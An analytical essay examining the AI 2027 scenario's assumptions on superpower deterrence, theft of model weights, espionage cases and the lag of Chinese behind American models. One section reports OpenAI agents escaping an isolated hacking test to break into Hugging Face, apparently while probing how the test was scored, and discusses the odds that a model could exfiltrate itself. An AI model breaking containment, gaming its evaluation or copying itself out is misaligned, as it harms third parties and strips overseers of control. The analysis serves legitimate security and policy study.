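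The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient, partly to deter conflict. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend AI facilities for a similar reason. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because each side could still strike back after an attack, which made striking first pointless, and that MAIM does the reverse by keeping both sides vulnerable. But a rival can't stop a fortified project, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect panic in that situation. The choice depends on whether a government has more to fear from a sudden attack or from a rival that completes its project unhindered.

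### Nuclear weapons and the prize for winning

MAIM and Aschenbrenner's case for racing both assume that a country with superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed rival. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree on much about the race.

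Fearon thinks AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defense against nuclear attack. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could test either under real conditions. The opposing country could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear peer. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine societies through mass subversion.

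Fearon's argument directly challenges Aschenbrenner's hopes of finding submarines and mass-producing interceptors. Neither man can cite a test, but the attacker has the harder task, because a handful of surviving warheads would make an attack a disaster. Fearon's argument is narrower than it may seem, though, because a country that is safe from invasion could still lose most of its economic weight and its influence abroad.

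Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. If China's leaders thought that an American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they might attack even if Fearon was right. The nuclear stalemate therefore eases the rivalry only if both governments believe it will hold.

Two other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, because governments have to guess at each other's abilities and plans. She thinks a faster, more open race could shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI improves. He does not dispute short timelines, and expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps's argument depends on the race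 being open as well as fast, but in *AI 2027* OpenBrain responds to competition by keeping its best models to itself.

The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control treaties don't suit AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military systems recognizable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Companies might join to avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

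The historian Niall Ferguson is more hopeful about treaties. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 warning that threats of all-out nuclear war were too dangerous to be believable. The United States later negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union, and Ferguson wants a similar détente over AI. This precedent gives the US and Chinese governments a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't solve the inspection problem. MAIM has the same difficulty, since its long-term plan depends on verification.

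### Doubts about a sudden leap

Mazarr also doubts that AI will improve as fast as *AI 2027* expects, though the objections so far would apply even if it did. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others. He thinks many advantages would take years to have an effect, because scientists would still have to confirm discoveries and factories to make things. Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

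If he is right, no government will reach a moment when it must strike or submit, so the situation that triggers both *AI 2027*'s ending and MAIM won't arise. He gives reasons to expect gradual progress but no measurements, so this part of his argument depends on whether his view of the technology is correct. His objections to bombing data centers don't depend on progress being gradual.

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough not to fall far behind, and prepare the country for AI-enabled cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to be enough on their own.

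Other writers question whether there is anything to win. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI, unlike the atomic bomb and the moon landing, has no clear end point, and recommends putting AI to work across society instead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would judge countries by their gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that is slower to reach advanced AI could later overtake the winner by coping better with those harms.

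The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) brought together two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. The participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten national security and global stability, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. They didn't think the risks depended on a single milestone.

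### How players responded in exercises

Tabletop exercises suggest how officials and other specialists might act in such a crisis. They are weaker evidence about whether the crisis is likely, because the organizers write the starting situation and the players have to accept it. RAND used its own scenarios, so its players weren't reviewing *AI 2027*. The workshop polls behind *AI 2027*'s security estimates are closer to a direct assessment, though not of the scenario as a whole.

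RAND has the largest program. About a year into it, Girven counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, whom RAND picks for their careers and knowledge. He says the program's aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

Several exercises for serving officials dealt with narrower problems. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, held in July 2026, a bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington in a cyber crisis set in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France act as cabinet members. None of these exercises tested whether a race to AGI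 would happen.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game about governments and AI companies, comes closer. Its developers found that the companies usually race each other, and that they emphasize safety to governments but often neglect it internally. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. MAIM predicts this behavior, but the game's rules and moderators influence it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

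Players face the question of racing most directly in RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran with six groups in *Infinite Potential* (2025). The players first learned that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for government support.

The players disagreed about how to respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about losing to China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Many players wanted a quick way to find out whether the claims about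 AGI were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

A mathematical model from RAND treats the decision to speed up AGI as the same trade-off, between the perceived gains of being first and the perceived risks. If officials accepted Fearon's and Mazarr's arguments, they would expect to gain less from being first and so have less reason to race, even if they expected AGI soon.

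## Theft of model weights

In *AI 2027*, China closes most of the gap with OpenBrain by stealing Agent-2. Dean's security supplement gives the reasoning behind this part of the story. It forecasts how well the leading American and Chinese projects will protect their weights and secrets up to December 2027, based partly on polls taken at AI security workshops.

### The security forecast

Dean rates both projects on RAND's scale at six dates. He also estimates how many OpenBrain employees can see much of its most valuable recent secrets, and how many of these employees are passing secrets to China, either as spies or under pressure.

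| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | SL1 | SL2 | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 | SL5 |
| DeepCent, weights | SL0 | SL1 | SL3 | SL4 | SL4 | SL5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

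Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights in December 2024, and that Google may have been at SL3. About 1,000 people at the leading companies worked with the weights as part of their daily research, so a single disloyal employee could do a lot of damage. Dean expected little to change in 2025, because DeepSeek was giving away models close to the best American ones, which made secrecy less valuable, and because broad access to the weights helped a company's own researchers.

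The incentive changes in 2026, when AI starts to speed up AI research and a lead begins to compound. OpenBrain then moves to SL3, mainly by restricting the high-capacity internet connections out of its data centers, but an intelligence agency can still get through. After the theft, the government helps OpenBrain reach SL4 by August and SL5 by December. DeepCent reaches SL4 sooner because much of its computing is at one site and because Beijing fears American hackers.

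Reaching SL5 by December 2027 is a very fast schedule. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some of the measures might take years. Its blueprint calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3, and for keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Serving users at SL5 would need equipment that nobody had developed yet. OpenBrain avoids part of this problem by keeping its best models in-house, and it has superhuman AI to help it reach SL5.

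The specialists RAND interviewed also disagreed about whether the top security levels are necessary or achievable. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case OpenBrain would never reach SL5.

### How much data a thief has to move

Weights are easier to guard than secrets because the file is so large. Dean expects the best model of April 2027 to take up 10 terabytes. To steal it within two months, the period he uses to define the levels, a thief would have to move 5 terabytes a month. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so that comes to roughly 2 megabytes a second, day and night. (Dean's own monthly figures for 2025 and 2026 are lower than this rule gives.)

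A data center normally sends out far more than 2 megabytes a second, a rate that a good home internet connection can carry. A theft at that rate could therefore go unnoticed unless OpenBrain closes most of its outgoing connections or accounts for the traffic through them. If the company can keep unexplained traffic well below 2 megabytes a second, the theft will take much longer than two months, and OpenBrain will have a better model by then.

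Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a fast theft instead. Chinese agents use the access of an OpenBrain insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, to copy Agent-2 in many small pieces from different servers in under two hours. The file is about 3 terabytes, whereas the best model in the supplement is 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April. Moving 3 terabytes in two hours takes an average of about 400 megabytes a second, 200 times the rate of the slow theft. The thieves accept that OpenBrain will notice, and an AI that monitors network traffic raises the alarm the same morning. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it started late and hadn't recruited the right people.

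Secrets have no such protection, since an employee can memorize the month's most useful kilobyte. Dean thought that at 2024 security levels, a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important methods. The forecast for secrets therefore depends mostly on how many people know them and how many of those people are disloyal.

He starts with a compromise rate of 0.5 percent, which he considers roughly in line with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The rate rises to 1 percent in 2026, or 20 people out of 2,000. OpenBrain then cuts the number of people with access to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December, which is possible because AI is doing most of the research. The last spy loses access in August 2027. The supplement's table puts OpenBrain at SL5 for secrets in December 2027, but its text gives 2028.

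Dean used a workshop poll to check whether OpenBrain could plausibly have no spies in December. The participants gave a 51 percent chance that a US government project would have at least one spy or coerced person among its 200 top researchers, even if it had selected them to avoid this. They gave about a 32 percent chance for a Chinese project. The US figure implies that about 1 in 280 researchers is compromised. At that rate, a team of 100 would have a 70 percent chance of containing no spy, so an OpenBrain without spies in December is plausible but far from certain.

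### The polls behind the forecast

The larger of the two polls took place at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 (78 percent) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a leading model from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. The statement didn't name China, and a theft in 2029 would also fit it, so the poll supports the idea of a theft better than it supports the story's date, which is almost three years before the deadline. People who attend an AI security workshop are also more likely than most to think that AI security is poor.

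In the same group of 27, 17 agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped, while 5 disagreed and 5 were neutral. Fifteen doubted that a whole project could reach SL5 within six months, even if the US government made AI security its top defense priority and had more than $100 billion to spend. The story is compatible with both answers, because in it the government steps in and the work takes most of a year.

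A smaller poll in January 2025 collected probability estimates. Dean reports ten participants but a 90 percent response rate, so only nine may have answered. The group's estimates were less optimistic than the story on each of the points below.

| Question | Average answer | What *AI 2027* assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals US weights in 2027, will Washington find out within a month? | 46.9% | Washington learns of it almost immediately |
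| If Washington finds out that China has stolen a model that can solve every problem on a standard hacking test, will it intervene urgently to reach SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | Washington intervenes, and SL5 takes ten to twelve months |
| Will a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant data center project, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | OpenBrain does so in December 2027 |

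Dean raised the first and third answers because AI progresses quickly in the scenario and the government is already paying attention. This is reasonable for the third answer, since the participants were thinking about the world as they expected it to be, but less convincing for the first, because that question already asked them to imagine a theft in 2027. For the second answer, he kept the intervention and allowed more time for it.

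Multiplying the first two answers gives a chance of about 15 percent that Washington would notice within a month and respond with a successful six-month push. The scenario requires only a slower version of that response, which is more likely, but nobody asked the group about it. The polls are also consistent with a substantial chance that China would have the weights without OpenBrain knowing. OpenBrain would then have no special reason to tighten its security, and China could steal the next model too.

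### Would China steal only once?

Some readers thought China would steal Agent-3 and Agent-4 too. They asked why it would stop after Agent-2 if it has insiders at OpenBrain and one of the world's best intelligence services.

AI 2027 depicts only one theft of model weights, though this was a close decision because another theft also seemed very plausible. There were two reasons for including only one. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the government could make a second much harder, fairly cheaply and quickly, and China would need longer to prepare. China would also gain less from a second theft, since it is only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027 and the stolen model would be old by the time a long operation succeeded.

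In the story, OpenBrain improves security cheaply by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centers. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, so OpenBrain calculates that a similar theft would now take more than three months. This might not stop an all-out Chinese effort, so American intelligence agencies also inspect the data centers and watch for signs that China is preparing one.

One researcher who commented on drafts of the scenario was less confident in these limits. He thought China would probably steal at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, because companies were moving toward smaller models with more of that training and a thief might be able to compress the stolen data. Transfer times support his view, since a connection that takes 90 days to carry 10 terabytes can carry 1 terabyte in nine days. Dean himself expects the best model to shrink to 5 terabytes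 by December 2027, which would halve the time even without compression.

RAND's interviewees disagreed about the same defense, limiting outgoing data. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. If such limits don't work, DeepCent could have had Agent-3, the story's first superhuman coder, by mid-2027, but it would still have lacked the chips to run as many copies as OpenBrain.

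### Thefts and espionage cases to December 2026

*AI 2027* sets the theft in February 2027, so events up to December 2026 can't confirm or refute it. They show what kinds of theft have already come to light.

As of early 2024, no public case appears to involve a foreign state stealing the weights of a leading American model. Two well-known models had leaked by then, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, but neither leak is known to have been a state operation. RAND counts them as one clear case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently.

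However, a lack of public cases is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Chinese companies can also benefit from American models by distilling them. Three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that this was happening (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

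Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied files containing company secrets to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company in China to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from his company about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to prosecutors, he had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

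In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, or knew he would, when he took the files.

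The other seven counts stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence was still longer than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consisted of five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

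After the August ruling, the case offers little evidence about Chinese intelligence and more about insiders. One engineer, Ding, took over 2,000 pages of secrets over nearly a year from the company that Dean rated highest for security, though this was before the period Dean was rating. The files described how to build and run the machines that train models, but they wouldn't have given anyone a working model.

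In a second case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The US Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers, a Saudi citizen hired in July 2025, with intercepting conversations. It lists no espionage charge. The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports that a court ordered him detained after prosecutors described his contacts with a Saudi royal. The allegations are unproven, and such contacts wouldn't by themselves show that he was working for a government.

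Whoever planted it, the recorder is the sort of cheap attack Dean had in mind. An hour of conversation is about 50 kilobytes of text, and under his test for secrets a thief can get only one important kilobyte a month. OpenAI found the device quickly, which counts in its favor. The case is also a reminder that these companies employ citizens of countries besides China, although *AI 2027* focuses almost entirely on China as the thief.

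Foreign intelligence services also target employees from outside the company. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against a Russian accused of spying on staff of Palantir, an American data company that works with Ukraine. His handlers allegedly told him to photograph employees' laptops at a coffee shop in Palo Alto, and they seem to have planned to break into those laptops through his own. Investigators found a notebook of addresses and detailed profiles of at least three employees, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees*. The same methods would work on people with access to model weights, though the motive in this case was the war in Ukraine and nobody has suggested that he was after AI models.

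Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence beyond his word. His claim is still more cautious than Dean's forecast of 20 compromised people at a single company by the end of 2026. Coxon also says the companies do very little vetting, and he wants mandatory background checks. OpenBrain's staff don't need security clearances until mid-2027, after the theft.

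### How secure the companies are

Companies seldom rate themselves on RAND's scale, so a comparison with the forecast is rough. Anthropic has published one of the clearer standards, ASL-3, which it put into effect when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders from stealing the weights, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company. It included early limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, the same defense OpenBrain relies on after the theft.

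RAND's SL3 covers insiders more fully than the 2025 standard does, so a company that met that standard would be somewhere between SL2 and SL3, close to where Dean put OpenBrain at the time. By its own account, then, Anthropic wasn't promising to keep out the attacker that matters most in *AI 2027*.

Outsiders' assessments from 2026 are no more reassuring, but most are thinly documented. Hayes's article *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, prompted by a separate affair at the chipmaker, relays secondhand reports of two break-ins. In one, friendly hackers looking for weaknesses got into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees within 72 hours. In the other, a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. If the reports are accurate, small teams did in a few days what a company at SL3 on RAND's scale should be able to prevent,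 though copying the weights would take more than getting into an internal system.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was blunter at a lecture event in Toronto. "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments," he said, according to Hayes. He wanted developers to be able to protect their models and algorithms from theft. This is only one remark, but he has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a company he helps oversee, and it fits what the workshop participants expected two years earlier.

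### A breach that came from the AI

The best-known security failure of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored. OpenAI paused some of its training afterward.

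RAND's levels describe how well a company can keep out human attackers, but they don't measure whether it can contain its own AI. Dean separately estimates the risk of *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its developers meant it to stay. He put the chance that OpenBrain's best model could do this at below 1 percent for December 2026, 4 percent for August 2027 and 30 percent for December 2027. The last figure is high even though OpenBrain is at SL5 by then, partly because the AI may be writing much of the security software.

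The agents that attacked Hugging Face were breaking into another company's systems, which is not self-exfiltration, but the attack showed that a leading company could fail to contain its models well over a year before Dean expected the danger to become serious. A model trying to copy itself would, like a thief, have to get terabytes of data out through whatever connections the company had left open.

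## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The further Chinese models trail American ones, the more China would gain by stealing an American model. In *AI 2027* the lag shrinks from six months to two months, while in Anthropic's good scenario it grows to as much as two years. The AI Futures Project expects a lag of three to six months through 2028, and Scott Alexander expects one to two years. Aschenbrenner gives no fixed figure because he thinks the lag depends on how well American companies guard their methods.

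Outsiders can't check the figures in *AI 2027* directly, because those figures count OpenBrain's unreleased models and outsiders can test only what a company lets them use. If American companies held their best models back for three months, a Chinese model that seemed six months behind would be nine months behind. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, called it "quite possible" that Chinese developers also had very good models in private, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Axios reports no evidence for this. All the measurements below compare models that outsiders have been able to use.

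### How a country with less compute can keep up

The leading company runs the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work. A follower that finds out which ones worked can skip the rest, and it can often find out legally. The AI Futures Project points out that rivals learn a lot from published papers, the documents released with new models, and talking to the models themselves.

Chinese developers also learn from each other. GLM-5, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in February 2026, uses a technique that DeepSeek developed for handling long texts. The model processes only the most relevant parts of the text instead of relating every word to every other, which reduces the computing needed, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Most leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. Competitors can download a model, study it, train it further or use it to generate training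 data, so one company's progress soon helps the others.

The two other ways to save compute are to train more efficiently and to distill a stronger model. DeepSeek became the best-known example of efficient training, and American companies have also accused it of distillation.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later. According to the company's technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters (learned numbers, or weights) but uses only 37 billion per token. This design, called a *mixture of experts*, lets a model store a lot of knowledge while limiting the computation for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

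DeepSeek added reasoning with R1 by giving the model math and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and reinforcing the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI had already shown with o1 how well a model could do by reasoning at length before answering, but it kept its method secret, whereas DeepSeek published its method and R1's weights.

The figure of about $6 million covers much less than early reports implied. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's main training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. It said this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The later estimate of $1.6 billion is closer to the cost of all DeepSeek's computing equipment, so both figures could be right.

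V3 was efficient, but roughly in line with the general trend. Its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of what GPT-4 took 21 months earlier, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It also scored somewhat higher than GPT-4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall to about a sixth in 21 months.

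An updated R1 from May 2025 is harder to explain this way. It used about an eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and matched its score. Epoch's compute figures are partly guesswork, but ordinary progress over three months wouldn't account for an eightfold reduction. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, it may have concentrated on the skills that benchmarks measure, or it may have trained the model partly on American models' answers.

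The AI Futures Project was impressed by DeepSeek's R1 but kept its forecast. It thought R1 was remarkable for its price but not ahead on absolute performance. Comparisons suggested that American models from around the same time probably gave even better performance for the money. The project also attributed DeepSeek's success to the many chips the company had bought just before export controls took effect, and it expected the controls to make such successes harder.

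R1's timing supports the project's caution. It came out a month after o1 but four months after o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's reasoning model that the public could use. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses the earlier date for its comparison. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese models of summer 2026 could do many of the same coding tasks as the American models that companies were paying for.

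### Chinese models in 2026

More Chinese companies became leading AI developers after R1. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing center for AI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model yet but still trailed the leading American models. In February 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, against 53 for Anthropic's best model at the time. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, and GLM-5.2 followed in June. The phone maker Xiaomi also joined the leading Chinese developers with its MiMo models.

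On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a website coding test. It cost 40 percent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

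K3's drop from third to ninth shows how the lag changes. A strong Chinese release narrows it at once, then each American release widens it until the next strong Chinese one. Two estimates made a few weeks apart can therefore differ by months without either being wrong.

Some of the most striking claims about China catching up are about benchmark scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That figure comes from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. When the best models score close together near the top of a test, two points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

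By late November the Chinese companies were losing ground. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, so these scores aren't comparable with February's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag of three to six months could grow to nine, but it doesn't explain the nine-month figure.

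By then, new American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American developers had got better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but may now delay it until 2027. If Moonshot loses access to foreign data centers, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of every six months. The reports about both companies come from GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting.

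The AI Futures Project's prediction did badly for over a year but looks better now. Chinese companies kept producing strong models under the 2025 controls, partly on smuggled and rented chips, although the project had expected even weak enforcement to make such successes rarer. Their delays came after Washington tightened the controls, as the project had recommended.

### Measurements of the lag

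Measuring the lag in months requires choosing which models to compare, on which tasks, and what counts as having caught up. Epoch AI and CAISI have both measured it across many subjects. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking, as does Barry's later estimate for Epoch in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

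| Measured by | Trailing models | Leading models | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese, since 2023 | Best American | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open, January to May 2026 | Best closed | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Best American | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Best closed | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
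| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It counted the world's best model as significantly better only if the open model scored higher in fewer than 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring.

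The measured lag depends on whether a statistical tie counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. Some later American models weren't significantly better than Kimi K2.6, so the lag is shorter if ties count. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

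The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. An open model that is "four months behind" can therefore be roughly one OpenAI generation behind in ability.

CAISI's statistical model estimates an ability for each AI and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The American model that most closely matched V4 was GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time.

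In DeepSeek's own results, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's results differ mostly because it used different tests. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the science questions to rule out a faulty setup.

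AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer exercises in simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack on a mock company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI found for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI warns against applying the result to other skills.

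Kimi K3 trailed by more, because Anthropic and OpenAI had by then made unusually large advances in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on the same mock network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, while K3 never did. However, K3 completed the whole attack on the mock network once in ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

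### "Open" does not mean "Chinese"

Several of these measurements compare open models with closed ones, and news reports often treat the results as the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps used to be quite different. In an earlier study by Epoch AI, open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, whereas Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Open models did better than Chinese ones because, for part of that time, the best open models were American, such as Meta's Llama.

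By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones was nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons still differ because OpenAI and Google also release open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. In April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower on the ECI than the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, so including China's closed models wouldn't have changed the result much. It could make more difference if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly.

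### Why the gap may be wider than it looks

Epoch says its four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because American companies don't always release their strongest models. CAISI's results for V4 illustrate the first problem.

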